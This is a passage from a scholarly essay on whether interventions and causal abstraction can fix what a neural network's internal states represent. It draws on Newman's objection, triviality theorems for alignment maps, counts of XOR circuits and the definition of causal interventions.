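| State 0 stands for Abbey | 6 | 6 |
| C and A each mean a move to a neighbouring stop | 16 | 8 |
| C means one step clockwise, A one step anticlockwise | 8 | 4 |
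| The clockwise and anticlockwise meanings, and state 0 stands for Abbey | 2 | 1 |

If we instead assume that C means "go to the next name in the alphabet", the edit that excluded the alphabetical pairing excludes the intended one. The intended pairing assigns Station to state 2 and Market to state 3, and Market does not follow Station in the alphabet. Which pairing the same experimental result excludes therefore depends on what C means, and the edit does not determine what C means.

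The states could stand for seasons instead of stops. We can pair 0, 1, 2 and 3 with spring, summer, autumn and winter, and let C mean the next season and A the previous one. Setting the state to 3 and feeding in an A then takes the state from winter to autumn, as this interpretation requires, and every other edit fits too. We can reject this interpretation only because we took C to be about a tram before we made any edits.

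In an example from Geiger and colleagues, what a variable represents also depends on what the inputs and outputs represent. A system receives two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One variable in their algorithm, B₂, records whether the second pair matches. They say that B₂ represents sameness, given what the inputs and outputs represent. B₂ represents two shapes being the same if the inputs stand for shapes, and two facial expressions being the same if they stand for expressions, though its causal role is the same in both cases.

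### When the structure is lopsided

The tram needs a separate tie because its ring is symmetrical. Suppose a branch line to a depot left the ring at Abbey, and the network had an extra letter for turning onto it that had an effect only in state 0. Fixing the meanings of all three letters would then leave only one pairing, because only Abbey has a branch line.

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tested how far asymmetry helps in trained networks. Each network classified handwritten digits and had ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to recover which digit each one stood for from its incoming weights, without running or editing the network. Lässig first measured how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of output neurons, then searched all 3,628,800 orderings for the one whose pattern of similarities was closest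 to the average pattern from five other networks.

For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, the best ordering identified every neuron correctly. For networks trained without it, the method identified 38% of the neurons, compared with 10% by chance, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. Lässig also repeated the search with fewer neurons, and with two it did no better than chance. One neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first, so swapping them, like rotating the tram's ring, changes nothing.

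Lässig's experiment shows that a fixed relation without symmetries can leave only one possible pairing between two structures, and that training can produce such relations. It does not show that relational structure alone completely determines what each neuron represents, as Lässig concludes. The method pairs neurons in one network with neurons in other networks, and it can assign digits to them only because someone had labelled the five reference networks. If those labels had swapped 3 and 7, the same match would have identified the neuron for 3 as the neuron for 7.

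### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made the general point about free relations in 1928, and Lewis credits him with anticipating Putnam's argument, apart from some mathematical detail. Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives, and what follows from that structure.

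Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, counts two systems as having the same structure when they are isomorphic. His examples include a ring of four people, each of whom knows only the two people next to them. Acquaintance is mutual, so we can flip the ring as well as rotate it, which gives the 8 pairings in the table's row for neighbouring stops.

Newman then argues that if Russell were right, we would know that some relation gives the unperceived events a certain structure, without knowing which relation. But as with Shea's music class, we can always construct a suitable relation, here by listing the pairs we want, so we learn only how many events there are. Newman concludes that a statement about structure is informative only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation". The 24 pairings in the first row of the table are a small example. If C can mean any operation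 at all, the edits show only that the states must stand for four different things.

Newman considers the reply that only real relations count, not fictitious ones that amount to a list of pairs. He thinks a real relation is nearly always available. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that holds between a and each of the others but not among the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is more than a list. Similarly, "next in the alphabet" is a real relation among the tram stops, although it depends only on what people happened to call them.

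Russell's defender would then have to say that some relations are important and others trivial. Newman objects that we know only which things these relations hold between, so we have no basis for ranking them. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he found absurd. Lewis comes close to accepting this with his idea that some referents are naturally more eligible than others. *Ramsey equivalence* is more sympathetic to Russell. It points out that mathematicians always privilege some relations when they describe a structure. A group, for example, is a set with a particular way of combining its members. So someone who claims to know only structure can consistently treat some relations as special, but they must still say which ones and why.

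Newman thought Russell had to admit that we know at least one relation directly. He suggested causal proximity, which holds between events that happen near each other or overlap. He also saw that this admission raises the question of why we could not know other non-structural things directly as well. In the tram example, "one step clockwise" corresponds to the directly known relation. The edits reduced 8 pairings to 4 because we had already assumed that C stood for that relation.

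Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell, arguing that Newman's charge of triviality fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. This is at least half right for a network. The finding that each C moves the network one step around a ring of four states is informative because it describes a definite relation, the change of state when the network reads a C. Edits could have shown that there were five states, or that the output did not depend on the state. Newman's objection applies instead to the claim that the things the states stand for form a ring under some relation or other.

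### Whether causal structure is different

Interventions reveal causal dependence, which suggests another way to resist Newman's argument. He constructs a relation by listing pairs, but such a list may be unable to reproduce a causal or lawlike connection. In 2006, the philosophers Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested something like this, proposing that we state a theory's structural content as a claim about physical necessity, meaning what holds in every physically possible situation.

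*Ramsey equivalence* proves that this doesn't help as long as the relation remains open. Newman's construction works in each possible situation separately, and we can combine the results into a single relation that has the required extension in every situation. Everything the theory calls necessary is then true of that relation. In the tram example, the alphabetical reading fits every string and every edit anyone could try, so it also fits the claim that C *must* take the tram to the "next" stop, if "next" means next in alphabetical order.

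Ruyant (2019) reaches the same conclusion about scientific theories in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*. Once we add possible situations, the structural claim is that the theory gets all observable results right in every physically possible situation, and that enough things exist to form the structure. This is a strong claim because it covers experiments that nobody will ever do, but it is still about observable results, which Putnam had already allowed for.

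Adlam (2025), in *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism*, argues for a view on which laws and causal roles are fundamental and the world's other features arise from them. One reason to hold this view is to avoid quiddities, which are hidden natures that properties would have independently of anything they do. A defender of the view can say that the relevant structure consists of the actual laws and causal relations, not just any relation with the right pattern. This answers Newman, but only by holding a relation fixed. Networks present a further difficulty. The causal relations that edits reveal hold among activations and outputs, so an edit to the tram network reveals no causal relation between state 2 and Station.

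### Which interpretations an edit excludes

An edit can rule out an interpretation that fits the fixed relations in every condition ordinary inputs have produced but violates them in a condition the edit produces. It cannot rule out an interpretation that preserves those relations everywhere, such as a rotation of the ring, or one that changes what the relations are, such as the alphabetical reading. This assumes we know which operations the network performs on its states, which intervention data may not settle in larger networks.

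Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick added a vector to a language model's activations that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing". If the words have their usual referents, the Poland result leaves open whether the vector takes a country to its capital or to its largest city, since Warsaw is both. The China result rules out "largest city", because Shanghai is larger than Beijing. But if the words' referents are in question too, we can let "China" refer to France and "Beijing" to Paris, and let "France" refer to China and "Paris" to Beijing. The vector still takes each country to its capital, and no further steering of this kind would reveal the swap.

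## Proofs that intervention data leave the network's algorithm open

We know the tram network adds 1 to its state when it reads a C because we built it that way. With a trained network, researchers have to infer which algorithm it runs and, separately, what that algorithm's variables refer to. The 24 pairings of states with stops involved only uncertainty about reference, since the network's rule for moving between states was the same under all of them.

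Uncertainty about the algorithm can remain even when nobody doubts what the inputs and outputs stand for. Suppose a network receives 1, 3 and 5 and outputs 9. Some internal state might stand for the sum of the first two numbers if the network adds 1 and 3 first, but the same state might stand for the sum of the last two if it adds 3 and 5 first. This is a problem for the view of Geiger and colleagues that a state's causal role can settle its content once the inputs and outputs have theirs, which requires the state to have one causal role, or at least one that matters more than the others.

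### Alignment maps

Each variable in the toy adding network had its own neuron, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. For example, suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b. Then a is half the sum of the two activations, and b is half their difference. To replace a with its value from another input, an experimenter computes a and b from the two activations, swaps a, and converts back, which changes both neurons.

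The rule for converting is an alignment map: it says which part of the activation corresponds to which variable. If φ is the map, and h_base and h_source are the activations on two inputs, the edited activation is

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's part taken from φ(h_source)).

The map has to be reversible so that researchers can convert its output back into an activation. They score the map by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches what the algorithm would output after the same swap.

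The map in this example is linear, since it only multiplies by constants and adds. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, which can produce odd results. Geiger and colleagues contrast their algorithm for comparing two pairs of items, in which B₂ records whether the second pair matches, with a circuit that uses two different intermediate variables. In the circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four items. No variable in the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but D₁ and D₂ agree exactly when it does, so we can reversibly recode the circuit using a new variable, "D₁ agrees with D₂". The recoded circuit has the same variables as Geiger and colleagues' algorithm and responds to interventions in the same way. However, some of these interventions, translated back to the original circuit, replace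 the rules that compute D₁ and D₂ rather than just overwriting their values.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, as with texts or digital images.
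2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network produce that output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
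5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, including ones that copy a value from a run that already contains swaps. Its map leaves the inputs unchanged and takes the network's output to be its top-ranked answer. Words like "cat" and "sum" therefore keep their usual meanings, but the algorithm between input and output can still be any that gives the right answers.

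The proof constructs a map for each layer. For example, a network that adds three numbers might have a layer whose activation is different for every input. The map recodes each activation as a pair of code numbers, either of which identifies the input. The activation for 1, 3, 5 might become (8, 8), and the one for 4, 5, 6 might become (17, 17). We assign the first code number to the algorithm's variable. From 17 we can recover the input 4, 5, 6 and then compute whatever the variable should hold, such as 9 if it is the sum of the first two numbers or 11 if it is the sum of the last two.

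Now we run the network on 1, 3, 5 and replace its first code number with the one from the run on 4, 5, 6. The result is (17, 8). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation it stands for. After the swap, an algorithm that adds the first two numbers first should output 9 + 5 = 14, and one that adds the last two first should output 1 + 11 = 12. We choose an activation from which the network gives the output our algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to use a different one for every mixed pair, which keeps the map reversible.

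The two cases use the same network and differ only in the map. For the mixed pairs, the map is little more than a table of the answers we wanted. The match is guaranteed in advance, as it is with Shea's method for the music class, but here the network's operations are fixed and we choose which states count as the variable's values.

Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in a line of "triviality arguments" that includes one by Putnam in 1988 and one by John Searle in 1992. These concerned the idea that a physical system runs a program if we can map its states onto the program's states so that the transitions match. With enough freedom in choosing the map, almost anything would run almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match the program's, even in circumstances that never arise. The theorem is a stronger triviality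 argument because its maps meet causal and counterfactual requirements of this sort.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, provided activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. Computers round these numbers, so the theorem strictly applies only to idealised networks. The third assumption can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce nearly every output in practice. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it or that a map found on some inputs would work on others, so the experiments matter a good deal.

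### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues first trained a small three-layer network to detect whether two pairs of items were alike, where each item was a list of four numbers. The network was over 99% accurate. For two of the three candidate algorithms, linear maps scored well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which seemed to show where the network stores its variables. The difference between layers disappeared when the researchers used a non-linear map, a reversible neural network with ten layers, which scored close to the maximum in every layer.

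They then repeated the experiment on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex maps still reached an accuracy of over 80% for the algorithm that makes both comparisons. But accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies the first item and works out the answer from there, stayed at around 50% with every map, about what guessing would achieve. Further tests suggested that the network encoded the first item and that the map was too small to use this.

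The language-model experiment used indirect object identification. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm picks the answer using one internal variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. The models were from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, models of every size reached 100% when their weights were still random.

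Random networks don't solve the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover them. Results on these networks show that ordinary training methods can find maps that carry out the algorithm's computation themselves, which the theorem doesn't address. A perfect score on an untrained network can't be evidence that the network learned the algorithm. At most, it shows that the activations still carry enough information about the input for the map to use.

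The results were more informative when Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training. The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000. Maps with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. So as the network learned, simpler maps were enough for a high score. That is some evidence that training brings the network closer to the algorithm, and it would be hard to explain if the high scores always came from the maps alone. But it doesn't establish how simple a map has to be for a good score to count as evidence. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly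 learn the task.

Another check is to test maps on new material. The non-linear map failed when the names in the test sentences were not in the training sentences. A map that worked by tabulating answers would fail this way, but one that had found a general record of the order of the names should have worked on new names.

### Counting the algorithms in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the problem also arises with much simpler maps, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the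 first. The researchers counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR correctly.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one search, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons whose activations could stand for its intermediate steps, with some activations counting as 0 and others as 1. They accepted a mapping only if it passed every interchange intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 such mappings, including some for each.

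In the other search, they started from the network. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining part, or circuit, that still computed XOR on its own. This left 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, consistent with how the neurons before it were read, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit.

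These totals may overstate the uncertainty, because a network may contain two working copies of the same mechanism, and finding both would be a discovery about the network. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which seems too strict if the network uses both. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same intervention tests perfectly is harder to dismiss.

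They also counted two readings as one if they differed only by swapping 0 and 1. That swap is a simple case of the reinterpretation discussed in the previous section, so their numbers measure uncertainty about the algorithm and exclude at least this part of the uncertainty about reference.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. But the numbers fell when a network had to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger than these networks but also compute far more, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them.

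Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a network has to be unique, since one that lets us predict and control the network may be useful even if it has rivals. Uniqueness does seem unnecessary for many practical purposes. It matters more if we want to know what an internal state represents, because two algorithms that predict the same outputs can assign different contents to the same neuron.

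Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by addressing an easier question, whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an algorithm, they make variants of one network by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether that network's activations resemble those of its variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the other network from the variants, and a score near 0 means the variants are reliably closer.

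They tried this on networks whose solutions they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting solutions averaged 0.01. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

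So the activations contain information about the algorithm that even a perfect interchange score may not reflect. But Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a set of permitted alignments, and they note that the definition becomes empty if every alignment is permitted. They also compare activations by how well a linear function converts one set into the other, which they chose for computational convenience. As with Lässig's digit networks, the method compares networks only with one another, so two networks could match perfectly whether both sorted numbers or both sorted something else that we had encoded in the same way.

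### Recovering hidden variables from interventions

Researchers in causal representation learning have proved more encouraging theorems about the related problem of recovering hidden variables and the causal relations among them. The only data are measurements that mix the variables together, taken before and after interventions on those variables.

Suppose a greenhouse has temperature t and humidity h, and two sensors read 2t + h and t + 3h. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) states conditions under which we can recover such hidden variables. The measurements must be linear functions of the hidden variables, as they are here. Each hidden variable must also undergo its own intervention, which cuts it off from its usual causes and makes it vary in a new way. The data then determine the whole causal graph, and the variables up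 to order and scale. For the simplest class of models, in which the hidden variables also depend linearly on one another, Chandler Squires and colleagues had shown in 2023 that one such intervention per variable is enough. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), they also showed that fewer are not enough in the worst case.

The leftover freedom is easy to see in the greenhouse. Let a be the humidity, and let b be ten times the temperature. The sensors then read a + 0.2b and 3a + 0.1b. These are the same readings as before, and any intervention that changes only the temperature changes only b. No measurement can tell us whether the first hidden variable is the temperature, or what units it comes in. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this freedom:

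Z_j = ψ_j(Z\*_π(j)).

Here Z_j is the j-th variable we recover, the starred variables are the true ones, π is an unknown reordering, and each ψ_j is a reversible function of a single variable. In the linear case, ψ_j multiplies by a constant. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions about the hidden variables, recovery up to order and scale is the best possible. Weaker interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, can leave the recovered variable mixed with those causes.

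This is the push-through construction, except that we may only rename and rescale the variables, not blend them. Under the theorems' conditions, interventions determine the causal structure but not which variable is the temperature. We would normally learn that from knowing that one of the interventions was a heater. A similar proposition in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) states that knowing which interventions act on the same variable is equivalent to knowing their targets up to a reordering of the variables. We could therefore learn that the first and fourth experiments changed the same variable without learning what that variable was.

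It is unclear whether trained networks meet the theorems' conditions. An edit to an activation changes numbers that we can observe exactly, but the theorems require it to change one hidden variable and no others. Whether it does depends on what the hidden variables are.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a network whose activations are already divided into blocks, one per concept. They show that the changes of coordinates guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks are reversible changes within a block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, provided that we update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept.

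Other changes can turn one kind of intervention into another. Suppose we replace the first of two binary variables with a record of whether the two differ. The old intervention "set the first variable to 0" becomes "copy the second variable into the first", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value. If we exclude the maps in Sutter's proof because they mix blocks, and every neuron is its own block, we must also exclude ordinary rotations, since a rotation mixes neurons. The theorem applies only once we have chosen the blocks, and it doesn't determine which to choose.

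### Linear maps as a finding and as a rule

In practice, most researchers avoid the trivial result by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. This excludes maps that serve as answer tables, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions even a reversible linear map can align a network with an algorithm it does not use. Conclusions about a network's algorithm still depend heavily on the restriction to linear maps, so we should ask whether researchers discovered it about networks or stipulated it.

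Linearity is partly an empirical finding, and it is common in neural networks but not universal. Geiger and two co-authors describe earlier work on a network that compares pairs, in which no grouping of the neurons matched the algorithm directly but a rotation was enough, though nothing guaranteed that it would be. Researchers have since found linear encodings of variables in arithmetic, factual recall and syntax. The board state in Othello-GPT at first seemed to have a non-linear encoding, until later work found a linear one. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. They did know of one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction indicates a symbol and its size indicates the symbol's position.

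Successful searches for linear encodings are weak evidence for the rule that *only* linear maps count, because most of those searches looked for nothing else. They could have failed, so their successes are real findings, but they could hardly have found nonlinear encodings. The 2025 paper that proved the triviality theorem describes an intuition that its training results favoured linear encoding, because linear maps improved along with the model, but acknowledges that it could not turn that intuition into an argument.

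There are two decent arguments for the rule. The first is that a layer starts by multiplying and adding the numbers it receives, so it can pick out a linearly encoded variable in one step, but it might need a further network to read a variable that only a ten-layer map can find. Geiger and colleagues emphasise the second argument, which is about prediction. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. Neither argument shows that linear maps are the only legitimate ones. They suggest that we should prefer maps that the network could plausibly use and that keep working on new inputs, and linearity is a rough stand-in for those two properties.

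The rule resembles Lewis's eligibility constraint, but it favors simple maps from the activations instead of short definitions from physics. Both rank interpretations by a standard that doesn't come from the data, and so rule out gerrymandered interpretations that fit the data perfectly. Both also face Goodman's problem with "grue", because simplicity depends on the vocabulary or coordinates we start with. If we describe a layer using the coordinates that a complicated map produces, that map becomes trivially simple, and the original neurons become complicated functions of the new coordinates.

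For networks, though, there is a reason to start with the original activations, because the weights multiply those and not our recoded ones, whether or not anyone has a theory about them. That makes the preference for linear maps less mysterious than eligibility and closer to a constraint set by the world. If the preference also improves predictions, it does more than exclude unwanted interpretations, as Devitt required of the causal relation he identified with reference.

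But Lewis's eligibility applies to referents, while linearity applies only to vehicles. Linearity can be a reason to prefer one way of dividing an activation into variables, and so one algorithm over another, but not to prefer one stop over another as the referent. If a larger network stored the tram's state along a single direction in its activations, that direction would be just as linear under all 24 pairings.

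## When the report of an intervention already contains an interpretation

An experimenter runs the tram network on the letters CC and then changes its state from 2 to 3. The network keeps its state in a register, a small piece of memory that holds one number. The experimenter could write any of these sentences in a lab notebook:

- "I set the register to 3."
- "I set the position variable to 3."
- "I made the network represent the tram as being at stop 3."

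Stop 3 is Market, three stops clockwise from Abbey. All three sentences might correctly describe the same edit, but each requires more to be true than the one before it. It is easy to move from the first to the last without noticing.

### What the three reports require

The report about the register is true only if the experimenter's words have their usual meanings and the register ends up holding the number 3. Nothing in the report concerns trams. Whether the register holds 3 depends partly on convention, because the chip physically holds a pattern of voltages and engineers decided which pattern counts as 3. But they also built the rest of the machine to respond to the voltages accordingly, and anyone can check the value by reading the register.

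The report about the position variable is true only if the network runs an algorithm with a variable that corresponds to the register. It also suggests that the edit changed this variable and no other. We can easily grant both claims for a network that we built ourselves with a single register, but for a trained network we need an alignment map, and the choice of map can determine which algorithm we find.

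If the experimenter had named the variable X or "season" instead of "position", the algorithm would make the same predictions and pass the same tests. So the name is either a convenient label or an unstated claim about what the variable represents.

The last report requires state 3 to stand for Market. Suppose the tram has really moved two stops clockwise from Abbey, to Station. On the intended pairing, the network had the tram's position right before the edit, and the edit made it wrong. But one of the rotations that fit the network equally well pairs state 0 with Market, 1 with Abbey, 2 with Bridge and 3 with Station. On that pairing, the network was wrong before the edit, and the edit corrected it. The register and the printed letters are the same on both pairings.

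This limits what an edit can show about misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two faces are both smiling, and an experimenter sets the variable B₂, which records whether they match, to "no match". The algorithm then gives the wrong final answer, and they conclude that B₂ can misrepresent. That seems right if B₂ represents whether the faces match. But the edit can't be evidence that it does, since the new value is an error only if it already means "no match". Geiger and colleagues derive that meaning from the contents of the inputs and outputs, which they assume at the start.

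Putnam's just-more-theory reply treats a proposed constraint as one more sentence to reinterpret. All three notebook entries are sentences, so in principle the reply could apply to any of them. But writing 3 into the register is enough to make the first entry true, so Putnam could dispute that entry only by reinterpreting the experimenter's own words. Writing 3 into the register makes the last entry true only if state 3 already stands for Market. If someone offers that entry as evidence for the pairing, "just more theory" is a fair reply even if we take the experimenter's words at face value, because the pairing came from the experimenter's description and not from the result. For the entry about the position variable, the result is evidence about the algorithm, given an alignment map, but it doesn't support using the word "position" for the variable.

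### Omar, Sofia and what counts as intervening

Dropping the word "position" still leaves the question of what it takes to intervene on a variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) examine this question for causal models in general in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, which begins with a dialogue between two invented researchers.

Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and found them correlated. Sofia is sure that A causes B. In her model, A varies around an average of 0, and B is A plus random noise. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep varying as before.

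After Omar's first attempt, A averages 2 and B still varies around 0. Sofia points out that this isn't what she asked for. After his second, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. After his third, B is always 5 and A varies around 0 as usual, and Sofia says she was right.

Someone who believed that B causes A could have done the same thing. Their model, fitted to the same data, predicts that setting B to 5 will raise A's average to 2.5. After Omar's third attempt, they could have accused him of tampering with A and told him to keep trying until the average was 2.5.

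Sofia's complaint about the second attempt might be correct, since people do sometimes disturb two things at once. But her only evidence for it is that her prediction failed.

Jørgensen and colleagues make the problem precise by distinguishing actions from interventions. An action is something a person does in the world, after which the measured quantities have some probability distribution. An intervention is an operation on a model. The model has a rule for each variable, which gives its probabilities in terms of its direct causes, and an intervention replaces one or more of these rules. An interpretation, written Int, takes each action *a* and returns the set of interventions that *a* counts as carrying out. The set may contain several interventions or none. (This use of "interpretation" is narrower than Putnam's, since it assigns interventions to actions and not referents to words.) A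 model is valid under an interpretation if, for every action *a* and every intervention *d* under consideration,

if *d* is in Int(*a*), then P_a = P_d,

where P_a is the distribution we would observe after the action and P_d is the one the model predicts for the intervention.

A model's predictions about interventions can never be wrong under what Jørgensen and colleagues, in an earlier version of the paper, called the "seemingly natural interpretation". On this interpretation, an action carries out an intervention if it gives the targeted variables their new rules, leaves every other variable's rule alone, and creates no dependencies that the model's causal graph excludes. In these models the rules, multiplied together, give the whole distribution, so an action that meets all three conditions must produce exactly the predicted distribution. An action that produces any other distribution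 must fail one of the conditions, so it doesn't count as the intervention and can't refute the prediction. Every model that fits the data collected *without* intervening is therefore valid for interventions too, whichever way its arrows point.

### The impossibility result

One might hope to repair the definition while keeping whatever made it attractive. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all look reasonable:

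- **D1.** If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** If an action counts as two interventions, the model predicts the same distribution for both.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies excluded by the graph doesn't count as an intervention at all.

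They prove that any interpretation that meets D1 through D4 is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose an action counts as intervention *d*. By D4, the observed distribution respects the graph, so there is some intervention *b*, perhaps one that replaces every rule in the model, for which the model predicts what we observed. We add *b* to the interventions under consideration. By D1 the action counts as *b*, and by D3 it still counts as *d*. By D2, the model must then predict the same distribution for *d* as for *b*, namely the one we observed. So an action can count as *d* only if the prediction for *d* is correct.

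D1 seems the least plausible of the four. Two different procedures can have the same result by coincidence, and experimenters usually know something about what they did apart from how it turned out. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that working scientists avoid the circle in roughly this way, because protocols, background knowledge and shared conventions restrict which actions count. They object that these restrictions mostly go unstated, even though whether an experiment refutes a model depends on them. They doubt that we can rely on shared intuitions when a language model proposes an experiment and a human scientist carries it out.

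### Two ways out, and the case of total cholesterol

Jørgensen and colleagues examine several interpretations that avoid the circle. One drops D1 and allows only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Another drops D2, so an action is an intervention on a variable whenever it gives that variable the specified new rule, even if it also changes other variables' rules. They call this the single-node interpretation because, if every available action changes only one variable's rule, a model that describes the system correctly is always valid under it.

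Under both interpretations, a clumsy action can refute a correct model. Omar's attempts show this if we assume that Sofia is right. If we recognise only perfect interventions, his first attempt counts as an intervention on A alone, because A's distribution changed while B still depended on A. Sofia's model then predicts that B will average 2, like A, but B averaged 0. On the single-node interpretation, the second attempt counts as setting B to 5, and her model is refuted again because A was always 1. The third attempt does refute the rival model on this interpretation, but by then we have already rejected the correct one.

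In other cases the refutation is what we want. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Jørgensen and colleagues use made-up numbers in which both kinds average 0 and a score for heart disease is

score = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

Suppose a researcher measures only the total and the score. On average the score is half the total, so the researcher draws an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease. According to this model, raising the average total by 1 should raise the average score to 1/2. Someone then raises the average LDL by 1 and leaves HDL alone. The average total rises by 1, as the intervention requires, but the average score is 2.

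Under either non-circular interpretation, this action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the model is wrong. The researcher can discover this without knowing that there are two kinds of cholesterol. Under the circular interpretation, the action counts as an intervention on both total cholesterol and the score because it changes the relation between them, so it doesn't show that the model is wrong about interventions on the total alone. Only actions that raise LDL and HDL equally count as interventions on the total alone, and the prediction of 1/2 is correct for those.

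The difficulty arises because "raise total cholesterol by 1" can describe several different interventions. Raising LDL alone gives a score of 2, raising LDL and HDL equally gives 1/2, and raising HDL alone would give −1. Reversing the arrow doesn't help, because Jørgensen and colleagues show that on the single-node interpretation neither direction gives a valid model of these two variables.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that produces the intended change. If we want to know how smoking affects the heart, we should probably ignore participants who take up smoking and start exercising hard to compensate. This resembles Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which relies on the most similar possible world, and it has the same weakness of needing a standard for the comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a figure can go to any of three places on the left, two of which carry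 a reward. A model predicts a reward two times out of three for going left. That is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three places at random. But if the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the figure always goes to the nearest place, which has no reward. The standard also has to come from outside the model, because measuring simplicity by how many of the model's variables an action changes would make the account circular again.

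### "One variable and nothing else"

Interpretability researchers often want to claim that an edit changed one represented variable and nothing else. This has to mean that nothing else changed except as an effect of that variable, because the edit is meant to change what the network does next, so the literal claim is almost never true. To check the claim, we need to know which changes are effects of the variable, which is part of what we are supposed to learn from the causal model.

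When a report describes an intervention on an individual activation, the interpretation it contains is harmless. Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an unusual case because there seems to be no ambiguity about what counts as an intervention on a neuron. The network's wiring is itself a causal model, and we have good reason to believe it because people built the network that way. The existence of rival models that fit equally well gives us no reason to doubt the wiring, so we can use even the circular interpretation and accept the report about the register.

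The variables of a higher-level algorithm are different. Causal abstraction translates interventions on them into interventions at a lower level. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that in most sciences this only postpones the question of what counts as an intervention, because we then have to answer it at the lower level. For networks we can stop at the activations, but knowing which activations the experimenter changed doesn't tell us which of the algorithm's variables changed. For that we still need the translation, which researchers have to find or choose.

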